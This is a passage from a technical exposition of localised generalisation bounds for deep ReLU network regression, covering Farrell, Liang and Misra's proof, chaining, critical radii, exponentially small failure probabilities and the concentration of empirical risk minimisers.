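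E[g] - Eₙ[g] ≤ 2(1+α) Rad(G) + √(2Vγ/n) + b(1/3 + 1/α)γ/n.

Here Eₙ is the average over the training data. The same bound holds for Eₙ[g] - E[g].

The last two terms resemble Bernstein's bound for a single function, and the first is there because the bound holds for every function in the class at once. With α = 1/2, Rad(G) has the factor 3 and bγ/n has the factor 7/3. A second version replaces Rad(G) with the empirical complexity. It holds with probability at least 1 - 2e^(-γ), and its factors at α = 1/2 are 6 and 16/3. Farrell and colleagues quote both versions with smaller constants in the last term, which does not affect the rate.

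For the whole class, V is a constant and the variance term is again of order 1/√n. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson note that the theorem is not useful in that case, because simpler inequalities do better. The theorem becomes useful for a subset of the class with a small V.

According to *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (2007), a published comment on Koltchinskii's article, Talagrand's inequality improves the dependence on the failure probability in most such results from a power of 1/δ to log(1/δ). Proofs without it can reach the same order of error.

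### The bound of Farrell, Liang and Misra

Their theorem covers least squares and several other loss functions. Write ℓ(f) for the loss of f on one observation. The theorem assumes the following:

- The observations are independent and identically distributed.
- The outcomes and f₀ lie between -M and M, and the network outputs between -2M and 2M.
- The loss is Lipschitz. On any observation, the losses of f and g differ by at most C_ℓ times the gap between f(x) and g(x).
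- The loss is curved around f₀. The excess loss E[ℓ(f)] - E[ℓ(f₀)] lies between c₁‖f - f₀‖² and c₂‖f - f₀‖², for positive constants c₁ and c₂.
- The estimator f̂ minimises the average training loss over the class.
- n exceeds both the pseudo-dimension P of the network class and (2eM)².

Let ε be the approximation error, measured by the largest gap over all inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 - e^(-γ),

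‖f̂ - f₀‖² ≤ C [ W L log W · log n/n + (log log n + γ)/n + ε² ].

The constant C does not depend on n. The average squared gap at the training inputs satisfies a bound of the same form.

For the network with 25 parameters and two hidden layers, with n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 0.0022 and the second is 0.000007.

For the loss ½(Y - f(X))², the curvature constants are c₁ = c₂ = ½. The Lipschitz constant is 3M, because |Y - f(X)| can reach 3M. Farrell and colleagues give M, but this mistake changes only C. Logistic regression, where f is the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, also qualifies, as do Poisson, gamma and multinomial logistic regression. In logistic regression, the curvature weakens when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the log-odds range from -5 to 5, so that probabilities range from 0.7% to 99.3%, c₁ is about 0.0033, and the first term of the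 bound grows like 1/c₁². Farrell and colleagues note that, for least squares alone, a similar result follows from a 2011 book by Koltchinskii.

The theorem puts no limit on the weights. Farrell and colleagues argue for this with the function

f₀(x) = ½ReLU(ζx + 1) - ½ReLU(ζx - 1),

which two hidden units can represent for any slope ζ. If no weight may exceed 1, they say, the network needs a width of 2ζ, and the expected error rises from order 1/n to order ζ/n. The width requirement is right for one hidden layer. Deeper networks can avoid it, because a layer that adds two copies of the same signal doubles it, so about log₂ ζ extra layers of a few units produce the slope. For ζ = 1,000, that means ten narrow layers instead of 2,000 units.

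### Separating the approximation error

The proof starts by splitting the error in two. Let f_ε be the network in the class that lies within ε of f₀ at every input. Its training loss is at least that of f̂. Curvature bounds c₁‖f̂ - f₀‖² by the excess loss of f̂, and adding the non-negative quantity Eₙ[ℓ(f_ε)] - Eₙ[ℓ(f̂)] gives

c₁‖f̂ - f₀‖² ≤ (E - Eₙ)[ℓ(f̂) - ℓ(f₀)] + Eₙ[ℓ(f_ε) - ℓ(f₀)].

f₀ is usually outside the class, so the minimiser can have a larger training loss than f₀. The argument therefore has to go through f_ε.

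The second term on the right, the bias term, involves a single fixed network, so Bernstein's inequality is enough to bound it. The loss difference has mean at most c₂ε² and standard deviation at most C_ℓε, so the term is of order ε² + γ/n with high probability.

The first term is the empirical-process term. The network f̂ depends on the data, so the proof must bound this term for many networks at once.

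### One step of improvement

Suppose we already know that ‖f̂ - f₀‖ ≤ r₀. This is always true for r₀ = 3M, because f̂ lies between -2M and 2M and f₀ between -M and M. Apply the uniform inequality to the loss differences ℓ(f) - ℓ(f₀) of all networks within r₀ of f₀. By the Lipschitz condition, their variance is at most C_ℓ²r₀² and their range at most 6MC_ℓ. The empirical-process term is then at most

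6 × (empirical complexity of the loss differences) + C_ℓ r₀√(2γ/n) + 32MC_ℓγ/n.

By the contraction inequality, passing functions through a Lipschitz map raises their Rademacher complexity by at most a constant factor, so the Rademacher complexity of the loss differences is at most 2C_ℓ times that of the functions f - f₀.

We next bound this complexity with a cover. The pseudo-dimension gives covers in which distance is measured at the sample points, whereas r₀ is a distance over the whole input distribution. Let ‖f - f₀‖ₙ be the root mean square gap at the training inputs. The proof therefore has to show that every network within r of f₀ over the input distribution also satisfies ‖f - f₀‖ₙ ≤ 2r.

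The uniform inequality shows this as well, now applied to the squared gaps (f - f₀)². They lie between 0 and 9M², and their variance is at most 9M²r². Squaring is a Lipschitz map with constant 6M on this range, so their complexity is at most 6M Rad(r). With probability at least 1 - e^(-γ), every network within r of f₀ satisfies

‖f - f₀‖ₙ² ≤ r² + 18M Rad(r) + 3Mr√(2γ/n) + 21M²γ/n.

If r² is at least 18M Rad(r) and at least 20M²γ/n, the right-hand side is at most 4r², which is the required comparison. The comparison can fail at smaller radii, where the sampling error in the squared gaps may be larger than the squared gaps themselves.

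### Dudley's integral

We still need to bound the complexity of the networks within ρ = 2r₀ of f₀ on the sample. The simplest method uses a single cover of radius τ with N centres. Replacing each network with its nearest centre adds at most τ to the bound. The other term is the expected maximum of N averages of randomly signed terms, one average per centre. Each average has standard deviation at most ρ/√n, so this term is at most ρ√(2 log N/n).

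Dudley's method, called chaining, uses a sequence of covers whose radii halve each time. It reaches each function from a coarse centre through a series of finer ones. A link between covers of radius about τ has length of order τ, so its random sum costs only about τ√(log N(τ)/n) instead of ρ√(log N(τ)/n). Adding up the links gives an integral:

complexity ≤ inf [ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(τ)) dτ ],

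where the integral runs from α to ρ and the infimum is over α between 0 and ρ.

For networks, log N(τ) is at most P times a logarithm. Farrell and colleagues set α = 2r₀√(P/n), which is below 2r₀ only if n exceeds P. For r₀ ≥ 1/n and n ≥ (2eM)², the complexity is then at most

56 r₀ √(P log n/n).

Chaining matters less here than for larger classes. Since log N(τ) grows only logarithmically as τ shrinks, a single cover with τ = ρ/√n gives the same order as chaining. The class of functions of one input with values and slopes between -1 and 1, for example, is larger, with metric entropy that grows like 1/τ. For that class at ρ = 1, a single cover gives a complexity of order n^(-1/3), and chaining gives n^(-1/2).

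Putting the pieces together, the step turns the knowledge that ‖f̂ - f₀‖ ≤ r₀ into

c₁‖f̂ - f₀‖² ≤ r₀ [ K√(P log n/n) + C_ℓ√(2γ/n) ] + B.

Here K = 768C_ℓ in the published proof, and B collects the terms of order ε² + γ/n. Apart from B, the right-hand side is proportional to r₀, while the left-hand side is a squared distance, so the new bound is smaller than r₀² when r₀ is large.

### The radius shrinks, then stops

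In slides on the paper, Farrell describes the proof as recursive improvement, because the new bound can serve as the next r₀. For example, with all constants set to 1, γ and B ignored, P = 100 and n = 1,000,000, √(P log n/n) is 0.0372, so the rule becomes r₁² = 0.0372 r₀. The table starts from r₀ = 3.

| Round | Distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.0124 |
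| 3 | 0.064 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.0018 |
| Limit | 0.037 | 0.0014 |

The first round gives the same result as a single bound over the whole class, a multiple of the square root of P log n/n. Further rounds converge to P log n/n, which is about 80 times smaller.

Each round halves the logarithm of the ratio between the current distance and the limit. Four rounds bring the squared error within a factor of 2 of the limit, and five are enough with a trillion observations. Approximation error raises the limit. With B = ε² = 0.0005, the squared error settles at 0.0023 instead of 0.0014.

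### The critical radius

The improvement stops at the critical radius r\*. Farrell and colleagues define it as the smallest r such that

18M Rad(s) < s² for every s ≥ r.

Above r\*, the squared distance exceeds the sampling error of the networks within that distance. In the linear example with D fixed functions, Rad(s) is at most s√(D/n), so s² exceeds 18M times this bound when s > 18M√(D/n). The squared critical radius is therefore at most 324M²D/n, which is of the order of the number of parameters divided by n, as in ordinary linear regression.

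The definition refers to every s ≥ r because the two curves may cross several times. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson rule out multiple crossings by adding every scaled-down copy of each function to the class. The local complexity then grows no faster than the distance, so the curves cross only once.

For networks, the same steps as before bound the complexity near r\*. The norm comparison holds at radius 2r\* with probability at least 1 - 1/n, and the remaining samples contribute at most 3M/n. Hence r\*² is at most a constant times r\*√(P log n/n), and dividing by r\* gives

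r\*² ≤ constant × P log n/n.

The pseudo-dimension bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues then lets us replace P with a constant times W L log W, which gives the first term of the theorem.

### Shells of doubling radius

The uniform inequality requires a radius fixed before the data arrive, but the distance from f̂ to f₀ is random. Farrell and colleagues therefore fix a list of radii r̄, 2r̄, 4r̄, …, 2^l r̄ and require the inequalities to hold at all of them. The radii divide the class into an inner ball around f₀ and l shells.

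Write A for the factor in square brackets in the one-step bound. Choose r̄ to be at least r\*, at least 8A/c₁ and at least √(2B/c₁). Now suppose f̂ lay in the shell between r₀/2 and r₀, where r₀ is one of the doubled radii. The one-step bound would give

‖f̂ - f₀‖² ≤ (A r₀ + B)/c₁ ≤ (1/16 + 1/8) r₀²,

so the distance would be at most 0.44r₀. This contradicts the assumption that it is at least r₀/2. No shell can contain f̂, which must therefore lie in the inner ball, and r̄² is the final bound on the squared error.

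The argument fails only if one of the inequalities fails at one of the radii. Farrell and colleagues bound the probability of this by 6l e^(-γ), and they reduce the bound to e^(-γ) by replacing γ with γ + log(6l) throughout. The outermost radius must be of order M and the innermost at least of order √(log n/n), so l is about log₂(2M√(n/log n)), which grows like log n. So log(6l) grows like log log n, which explains the log log n term in the theorem.

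With M = 1 and a million observations, there are 9 shells and log(6l) is 4.0. With a trillion observations, there are 18 shells and log(6l) is 4.7. This term grows like log log n and is always smaller than the complexity term W L log W · log n, so it never determines the rate.

Other proofs avoid most or all of this loss. Koltchinskii describes a version that iterates the one-step bound directly, using radii that do not depend on the data. After N rounds, the bound holds with probability at least 1 - Ne^(-γ). Four or five rounds are enough in the numerical example, so the loss is smaller than with shells.

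Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson remove the log log n term. Like Schmidt-Hieber, they divide each function by a weight that grows with its variance, and they apply the Talagrand-type inequality only once. The shells enter only in the bound on the expected supremum. Each shell there contributes half as much as the one inside it, so all of them together cost a constant factor. For functions whose variance is at most a constant times their mean, such as the excess squared loss, the result has the form

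E[g] ≤ 2Eₙ[g] + constant × r\*² + constant × γ/n for all g in the class,

with probability at least 1 - e^(-γ). This resembles the bound for a single network on held-out data, with the squared critical radius as the price of using the training data. The constants are larger, however. In the basic version, the factor in front of the squared critical radius is 704 times a further constant, and enlarging the class with scaled-down copies reduces the 704 to 6.

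### What each assumption contributes

| Assumption | Step that uses it | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded outcomes and outputs | Starting radius; range terms in the uniform inequality; variance of the squared gaps | The Talagrand-type inequality does not apply directly |
| Lipschitz loss | Variance of the loss differences; contraction | Networks close to f₀ can have widely varying losses |
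| Curvature | Decomposition (lower bound); bias term (upper bound) | A small excess loss need not mean a small distance |
| Independent, identically distributed data | Bernstein's inequality; symmetrisation | Swapping an observation with its ghost can change the joint distribution |
| n above the pseudo-dimension | Conversion to covers; lower limit of Dudley's integral | The complexity bound can be as large as 2r₀, so the step gives no improvement |
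| Exact minimisation | Decomposition | A training loss up to Δ above the minimum adds a term of order Δ/c₁ to the squared error |

The most restrictive assumption about the data is that outcomes are bounded, which excludes even normal noise. Farrell and colleagues consider this restriction mild in practice. They point out that binary outcomes satisfy it automatically, and that many economic models with lagged outcomes as inputs make sense only if outcomes are bounded.

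### Localisation under weaker conditions

Koltchinskii's theorem applies to any class of functions with values between 0 and 1, without assuming curvature or a regression model. It bounds the excess risk, the amount by which the mean of the chosen function exceeds the smallest mean in the class. Instead of a ball around f₀, it uses the set of all functions with excess risk at most s, and the variance term depends on the diameter of this set.

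Localisation works as before if the diameter shrinks to zero with s. If two very different functions both have the smallest mean, the diameter stays above a fixed level and the bound cannot fall below order √(γ/n). This does not happen with squared loss when f₀ is in the class, because the curvature of the loss keeps every function with small excess risk close to f₀. The failure probability in Koltchinskii's bound is at most of order log(n/γ) e^(-γ), and adding log log n to γ again removes the logarithmic factor.

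Localisation does not always give a sharp bound. The 2007 comment on Koltchinskii's article describes a class in which the empirical minimiser's error is of order 1/n while the local Rademacher bounds stay constant. Koltchinskii considered it unclear whether this happens in actual statistical problems.

Farrell and colleagues point to work by Mendelson in 2014 and by Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan in 2015 that extends localisation to unbounded functions. The second group uses the offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a quadratic penalty inside the supremum:

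E[ sup (1/n) Σ (ηᵢ h(Xᵢ) - c h(Xᵢ)²) ],

where h = f - f₀ and c is a positive constant. A function far from f₀ gains from matching the signs but loses more through the penalty, so the supremum favours functions near f₀ without any explicit radius. The linear example shows the effect. If the D fixed functions are orthonormal on the sample and Zⱼ is the average of the signs multiplied by the j-th function, the supremum over all coefficients is Σ Zⱼ²/(4c). Its mean is D/(4cn). One calculation therefore gives the rate 1/n, with no shells and no iteration.

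More recent work concentrates on the bound for the expected supremum. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, by Ding, Li and Xue, replaces the requirement of a bounded class with a condition on its envelope F, a function that is at least as large as every |f| in the class. If every function in the class has root mean square at most σ < 1/4, the expected supremum is, up to a constant, at most the sum of two parts:

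- Dudley's integral over radii up to about σ, with the average metric entropy on the sample;
- the smallest value over T > 0 of T × (average metric entropy at radius σ/4)/n + E[F · 1(F > T)], where the indicator 1(F > T) keeps only the part of F above T.

The second part deals with large values. Raising the truncation level T leaves less of the envelope above T but increases the entropy term.

For differences between capped networks and f₀, setting T to the cap removes the last term. With σ = r₀, the two parts are of order r₀√(P log n/n) and M P log n/n. The inequality also removes the need for a separate norm comparison, even though the radius is measured over the whole input distribution and the covers on the sample. For bounded classes the improvement is modest, since Koltchinskii's article already contains a bound of the same form. The inequality helps more in regression with unbounded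 noise, where the loss differences have no fixed range. It controls only the mean of the supremum, so a high-probability bound still requires a concentration argument.

The lower cutoff in Dudley's integral also matters when the class is very large. Suppose we minimise the training loss over all β-smooth functions of d inputs instead of over networks. The metric entropy is of order τ^(-d/β). If d < 2β, Dudley's integral converges at zero, and the critical radius gives a squared error of order n^(-2β/(2β+d)), the minimax rate. For d = 1, β = 2 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.0006, compared with 0.01 from a global bound, ignoring constants in both.

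If d > 2β, the integral diverges as the cutoff goes to zero, and the bound decays more slowly. For light-tailed noise, Ding and colleagues obtain a squared error of order n^(-β/d), up to logarithms. With ten inputs, β = 2 and n = 10,000, this is 0.16 before constants, while the minimax rate gives 0.07. A network class with W parameters avoids this problem because its metric entropy grows only logarithmically as τ shrinks.

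## Why the failure probability is exponential in a power of the sample size

The general bound of Farrell, Liang and Misra depends on the failure probability δ only through the term γ/n, where γ = log(1/δ). The remaining terms are usually much larger than 1/n, so γ can be large, and δ = e^(-γ) extremely small, without changing the order of the bound.

### Choosing γ

Suppose that, for every γ > 0, a theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 - e^(-γ) that

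squared L2 error ≤ C(ρ + γ/n),

where ρ is the rate. As long as γ is at most nρ, the right-hand side is at most 2Cρ. The largest γ that leaves the order unchanged is therefore D = nρ, and it gives δ = e^(-D). If ρ = n^(-(1-a)), then D = n^a and

δ = exp(-n^a).

If the rate is n^{-r}, the power a is 1 − r. It lies between 0 and 1 because nonparametric rates tend to zero more slowly than 1/n.

For n = 10,000, β = 2 and d = 4, the minimax rate is n^(-1/2) = 0.01, so D = 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, doubling the bound gives a failure probability of δ = e^(-100), about 4 × 10^(-44). A typical δ of 0.05 corresponds to γ = 3 and adds only 3% to the rate term.

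Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024), in *A Statistical Analysis for Supervised Deep Learning with Exponential Families*, make the trade-off explicit. For any α between 0 and 1/2, and n large enough, they bound the squared error by a constant times

n^(-2α) + (approximation error)² + P log² n/n + log log n/n,

with probability at least 1 - 3exp(-n^(1-2α)), where P is the pseudo-dimension of the class. Here γ is n^(1-2α), and n^(-2α) is γ/n. A small α gives a tiny δ but a slow rate. Raising α improves the bound until n^(-2α) falls below the other terms, and after that it only makes δ larger. They choose α = β/(2β+d), which makes n^(-2α) equal to the minimax rate.

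### The theorem for fully connected networks

Theorem 1 of Farrell and colleagues makes this choice of γ for fully connected ReLU networks. It keeps the assumptions of their general bound and adds that f₀ has β bounded derivatives. The network has

- width H of order n^(d/(2(β+d))) log² n, and
- depth L of order log n.

Then, for n large enough, with probability at least 1 - exp(-n^(d/(β+d)) log⁸ n),

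‖f̂ - f₀‖² ≤ C [ n^(-β/(β+d)) log⁸ n + log log n/n ],

where C does not depend on n. The average squared gap at the training inputs satisfies the same bound. The version published in *Econometrica* in 2021 has the same width, depth, rate and failure probability as the 2019 draft.

γ stays free until the last line of the proof, which bounds the squared error by a constant times [n^(-β/(β+d)) log⁸ n + (log log n + γ)/n]. Setting γ = n^(d/(β+d)) log⁸ n makes γ/n equal to the first term, and the theorem follows.

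The rate is slower than the minimax rate because the proof converts Yarotsky's approximating network into a fully connected one with many more weights. Yarotsky's network has W weights, with W of order ε^(-d/β) log(1/ε), and some of its connections skip layers. A fully connected network has no such connections, so the proof adds units that only pass a signal on to the next layer. Each skipping connection needs at most L of these units, so the resulting width is at most WL plus the number of original units. A fully connected network of that width has on the order of (WL)²L weights. Nearly all of them are unnecessary for the approximation, but the pseudo-dimension bound depends on the total number of weights.

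The complexity term is therefore of order ε^(-2d/β)/n, up to logarithms, instead of ε^(-d/β)/n. Setting it equal to ε² gives ε² = n^(-β/(β+d)). Farrell and colleagues point out that a better approximation result for fully connected networks would improve the theorem without changing the rest of the proof. Kohler and Langer's construction provides such a result, and inserting it into the general bound gives the minimax rate up to logarithms. The power of n in the exponent of the failure probability then falls from d/(β+d) to d/(2β+d).

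### Least squares with D coefficients

Ordinary least squares shows why D works as an effective dimension. Suppose f₀ is a linear combination of D known functions, the inputs are fixed, and the noise is normal with variance σ². Least squares projects the outcomes onto the D-dimensional space that these functions span at the sample points. The error of the fit is the projection of the noise onto this space. In orthonormal coordinates it consists of D independent normal variables, so the average squared error at the sample points is

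‖f̂ - f₀‖ₙ² = σ² χ²_D/n,

where χ²_D, a chi-squared variable with D degrees of freedom, is the sum of the squares of D independent standard normal variables. Its mean is D, so the expected squared error is σ²D/n.

An inequality of Laurent and Massart (2000), which *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection* (2015) restates, gives for every γ > 0

P(χ²_D ≥ D + 2√(Dγ) + 2γ) ≤ e^(-γ).

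With γ = D, the threshold is 5D, so the squared error exceeds 5D/n, in units of the noise variance, with probability at most e^(-D). For general γ, the threshold is at most 2D + 3γ, because 2√(Dγ) ≤ D + γ. Dividing by n gives a bound of the form "rate plus γ/n". *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (2026) makes the two coefficients equal and obtains 2.62(D + γ).

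The next table compares the inequality with the exact distribution for D = 100. Dividing the levels by n gives the squared error in units of the noise variance.

| Failure probability δ | γ | Exact level of χ²₁₀₀ | Level from the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 124 | 141 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 149 | 166 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 182 | 202 |
| e^(-100) | 100 | 440 | 500 |
| e^(-1000) | 1,000 | 2,406 | 2,732 |

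Until γ reaches D, the level stays within a small multiple of the mean. Beyond that, it grows almost in proportion to γ. At δ = 0.05, the exact level is 24% above the mean. The simpler calculation gives 3% because it omits ordinary fluctuations, which the constant C covers in a bound of the form C(D + γ)/n.

### Why the exponent cannot exceed the order of D

If each of the D normal variables is at least √5 in absolute value, then χ²_D ≥ 5D. A standard normal variable is that large with probability 0.0253, and the variables are independent, so all D of them are that large with probability 0.0253^D, or about e^(-3.7D). The failure probability at the level 5D therefore lies between e^(-3.7D) and e^(-D), so no sharper inequality can replace D in the exponent with a higher power of D.

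Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *On the Non-asymptotic and Sharp Lower Tail Bounds of Random Variables*, prove that, for universal positive constants c and C and every x > 0, the probability that χ²_D exceeds its mean by x is at least c exp(-C min(x, x²/D)). For x below D, the exponent is of order x²/D, as for a normal variable, and for x above D it is of order x. When x is a constant multiple of the mean, D, both expressions are of order D.

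The constant in the exponent is also known. *High-dimensional analysis of semidefinite relaxations for sparse principal components* (2008) shows that the probability that χ²_D exceeds (1+t)D is at least of order exp(-(D/2)(t - log(1+t)))/√D. The paper uses this bound only for t below 1, but the same steps work for any fixed t, with a smaller constant in front of the exponential. At t = 4, the bound is of order e^(-1.2D)/√D. For D = 100, the exact probability of exceeding 500 is about 2 × 10^(-54).

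A short argument extends the lower bound from least squares to every method. Take two regression functions f₀ and f₁ that are 2√t apart in L2 distance, for example two constants. No estimate can be within √t of both. Under normal noise with variance σ², the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two possible distributions of the data, which measures how easily the data distinguish them, is

n‖f₀ - f₁‖²/(2σ²) = 2nt/σ².

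Schmidt-Hieber uses the same formula, with σ = 1, in a lower bound on rates. By an inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber, the probabilities of failing under f₀ and under f₁ add up to at least half of e raised to minus this divergence. For at least one of the two functions, the squared error therefore reaches t with probability at least

¼ exp(-2nt/σ²).

At level t = KD/n, the exponent is 2KD/σ², which is of order D for any fixed K. Solving for t shows that any level that works for both functions must be at least σ²(γ - log 4)/(2n), so no estimator can avoid the γ/n term in the upper bounds.

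The example with small bumps explains why networks behave like least squares with D coefficients. At the resolution where the bumps start to become undetectable, the input cube has about D = n^(d/(2β+d)) cells. For the total error to be several times its usual size, the noise has to cause errors in many cells at once. The noise is independent across cells, so the probability of this is exponentially small in D.

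### Exponents for different networks and targets

The table applies the rule D = n × rate to several results, with n = 10,000, β = 2 and d = 4. It leaves out all constants and logarithms.

| Network and target | Rate | Power a in exp(-n^a) | D | Rate at n = 10,000 | δ = e^(-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Theorem 1 | n^(-β/(β+d)) | d/(β+d) | 464 | 0.046 | 3 × 10^(-202) |
| Fixed width, growing depth | n^(-2/(2+d)) | d/(2+d) | 464 | 0.046 | 3 × 10^(-202) |
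| Yarotsky's architecture | n^(-2β/(2β+d)) | d/(2β+d) | 100 | 0.010 | 4 × 10^(-44) |
| Inputs of intrinsic dimension d\* = 2 | n^(-2β/(2β+d\*)) | d\*/(2β+d\*) | 22 | 0.0022 | 4 × 10^(-10) |
| Sparse network, additive target | n^(-2β/(2β+1)) | 1/(2β+1) | 6.3 | 0.00063 | 0.002 |

Farrell and colleagues state the results for fixed width and for Yarotsky's architecture with γ free. The fixed-width networks have 2d + 10 units per layer and depth of order n^(d/(2(2+d))). The approximation result for these networks uses only one derivative of f₀, so their rate does not improve when β exceeds 1. This rate equals that of Theorem 1 at β = 2, and Theorem 1 gives a faster rate only when β exceeds 2.

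The fourth row concerns inputs that effectively occupy a low-dimensional part of the input cube. Chakraborty and Bartlett measure the intrinsic dimension of such inputs by the number of small balls needed to cover all but a small part of the probability mass of X, where that part shrinks with the radius. For inputs on a smooth surface, the intrinsic dimension is at most that of the surface. Their theorem holds for every d\* strictly above the intrinsic dimension, with failure probability 3exp(-n^(d\*/(2β+d\*))). It covers normal outcomes, for example, but covers binary outcomes only if their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

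The last row uses Schmidt-Hieber's composition model. Here f₀ applies functions g₀, …, g_q in turn, and each component of gᵢ has smoothness βᵢ and depends on at most tᵢ variables. The formula for the effective smoothness is

βᵢ\* = βᵢ × min(β_(i+1), 1) × … × min(β_q, 1),

and the rate is that of the hardest component:

φₙ = max over i of n^(-2βᵢ\*/(2βᵢ\* + tᵢ)).

No estimator improves on φₙ for the worst function in the model, as long as no tᵢ exceeds the number of inputs of f₀ or of any earlier function in the sequence. The effective dimension is D = nφₙ, and the theorem requires the network to have on the order of D log n non-zero parameters. The high-probability bound derived earlier from the proof contains the term γ/n, so γ can again grow to nφₙ before this term exceeds φₙ.

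In an additive model, f₀(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each inner function depends on one variable, and the outer function is a sum, which is infinitely smooth. The rate is then n^(-2β/(2β+1)) for any number of inputs. A rough outer function can make the rate slower. If the inner functions have smoothness 2 and f₀ applies an unknown function of smoothness 1/2 to their sum, the effective smoothness of the inner functions falls to 1, which gives them a rate of n^(-2/3). The outer function has the slower rate n^(-1/2), so D rises from 6.3 to 100.

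### Reading a very small δ

In the table, the theorems with the slowest rates have the smallest failure probabilities because a is 1 minus the exponent of the rate. This does not make them more reliable. A fair comparison of two theorems uses the same γ in both. With equal constants and n = 10,000, the bound is (100 + γ)/n for Yarotsky's architecture and (464 + γ)/n for fully connected networks, so the bound for Yarotsky's architecture is smaller at every γ. At γ = 464, the bounds are 0.056 and 0.093.

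The contrast is larger with ten inputs. For a function with two bounded derivatives and no further structure, D is n^(5/7), or about 720, and δ = e^(-D) is about 10^(-313). If the function is also additive, δ rises to 0.002. An analyst who wants δ = 10⁻⁶ in the additive case can set γ = 13.8, and the bound becomes (6.3 + 13.8)/10,000 = 0.002, which is still 36 times smaller than the rate of 0.072 without structure.

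A small δ also gives no information about the constant C. Under the assumptions of Farrell and colleagues, the squared error can never exceed 9M². With M = 1, a rate of 0.01 and C = 1,000, the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is at least 10. The error is below 10 on every sample, so the probability of 1 - e^(-100) adds no information. The constants in such proofs are large. For squared loss with M = 1, the proof of Farrell and colleagues puts a factor of more than a billion in front of P log n/n.

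C can hide a dependence on the number of inputs as well. Chakraborty and Bartlett show that, if X has a bounded density, the factor due to d is at most

d^(2⌊β⌋(β+d)/(2β+d)),

where ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down. They emphasise that this grows only polynomially in d, whereas the constants in earlier approximation results can grow exponentially. For β = 2 and d = 4 the factor is 4³ = 64, and the failure probability 3exp(-n^(d/(2β+d))) is the same with or without it.

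### What a small δ makes possible

The exponential tail is useful in practice when an analyst fits many networks, since few need a failure probability of 10^(-44) for a single one. Reducing δ increases the bound only slightly, so the analyst can divide δ among the fits. For K networks of similar size to satisfy their bounds together with probability 0.95, the union bound requires γ = log(20K). With D = 100, this adds 3% to the rate term for one network, 10% for a thousand and 17% for a million.

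The same reasoning applies when an analyst refits the network after each new observation. Suppose the bound at sample size n fails with probability at most exp(-√n), as in the example with D = √n. By the union bound, the probability that it fails at any sample size from 10,000 onwards is at most the sum of exp(-√n) over those sample sizes, which is below 10^(-41). If δ were 1/n, the sum would be infinite and the union bound would give no guarantee. Because the sum of exp(-n^a) over all n is finite for every a > 0, the bound also holds, with probability one, at every sample size beyond some random point.

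The conversion to a bound on the mean is almost free as well, and the same step bounds the second moment. If the squared error Z is at most t except with probability δ, then

E[Z] ≤ t + 9M²δ and E[Z²] ≤ t² + 81M⁴δ.

For δ = exp(-n^a), the extra terms are eventually smaller than any power of 1/n. Chakraborty and Bartlett derive their bound on the expected error as a corollary of their high-probability bound, with the same rate and logarithmic factors. The second inequality also bounds the spread of Z.

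### How the error concentrates around its mean

The bounds so far are one-sided and contain a constant, so the actual error could be far below the stated level or vary by a constant factor from sample to sample. Other work shows that some estimators have almost the same error on nearly every sample.

van de Geer and Wainwright (2015), in *On concentration for (regularized) empirical risk minimization*, study least squares with fixed inputs and normal noise of standard deviation σ. The class must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Let m₀ be the mean of ‖f̂ - f₀‖ₙ, the root mean square error at the sample points. For every γ > 0, the probability that this error exceeds m₀ + σ√(2γ/n) is at most e^(-γ), and the probability that it falls below m₀ - σ√(2γ/n) is also at most e^(-γ).

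Their proof uses the fact that the minimiser over a convex class is the point of the class nearest to the data, and that moving the data by some distance moves this point by at most the same distance. The error therefore changes by at most ‖ξ - ξ′‖ₙ when the noise changes from ξ to ξ′. A 1975 theorem of Borell shows that a function of normal variables that changes this slowly stays close to its mean. The size of the class affects m₀ but not the fluctuation, which is always of order σ/√n.

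For n = 10,000, σ = 1 and m₀ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.137 with probability at least 0.999, so the squared error is at most 0.019. If we knew only that the mean squared error was 0.01, Markov's inequality would bound the squared error by 10 at the same δ. So in this setting, a bound on the mean is enough for a high-probability bound with log(1/δ). Since (m₀ + σ√(2γ/n))² ≤ 2m₀² + 4σ²γ/n, the bound on the squared error again has the form "rate plus γ/n".

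Network classes are not convex, because the average of two networks of width H generally needs a network of width 2H. Without convexity, the conclusion can fail. Let n = 10,000 and σ = 1, and let the class contain f₀ and 10,000 other functions, each at distance 0.0762 from f₀ on the sample, whose differences from f₀ are orthogonal to one another at the sample points. One of these functions has a smaller training loss than f₀ exactly when its standardised correlation with the noise exceeds 3.81. The largest of 10,000 independent standard normal variables exceeds 3.81 about half the time, so the squared error of the minimiser is zero on about half of all samples and 0.0058 on the rest. It does not concentrate around its mean, although a bound of order (log N + γ)/n, where N is the number of functions, still holds.

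For more general losses, van de Geer and Wainwright prove a second theorem that resembles localisation. Let E(s) be the expected largest gap between the mean and the sample average of the loss differences, over functions with excess risk at most s². The square root of the minimiser's excess risk concentrates around the value s₀ that minimises s² - E(s). The theorem requires s₀ to be much larger than √(log n/n), the class to be bounded, and the curve s² - E(s) to rise steeply enough on both sides of its minimum. In the example with 10,001 functions, the last condition fails because the curve has two almost equally low points, at 0 and 0.0762. All their methods for verifying this condition rely on some form of convexity.

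Saumard (2017), in *A concentration inequality for the excess risk in least-squares regression*, extends this approach to random inputs and to noise whose variance depends on the input. These results concern the size of the error, but two fits with equal errors can be very different functions. According to *On the Concentration of the Minimizers of Empirical Risks* (2023), much less is known about how closely the minimisers cluster.

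Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, address this question for convex classes with fixed inputs and standard normal noise. They define a radius ε\* by

log N(ε\*) = nε\*², up to constants,

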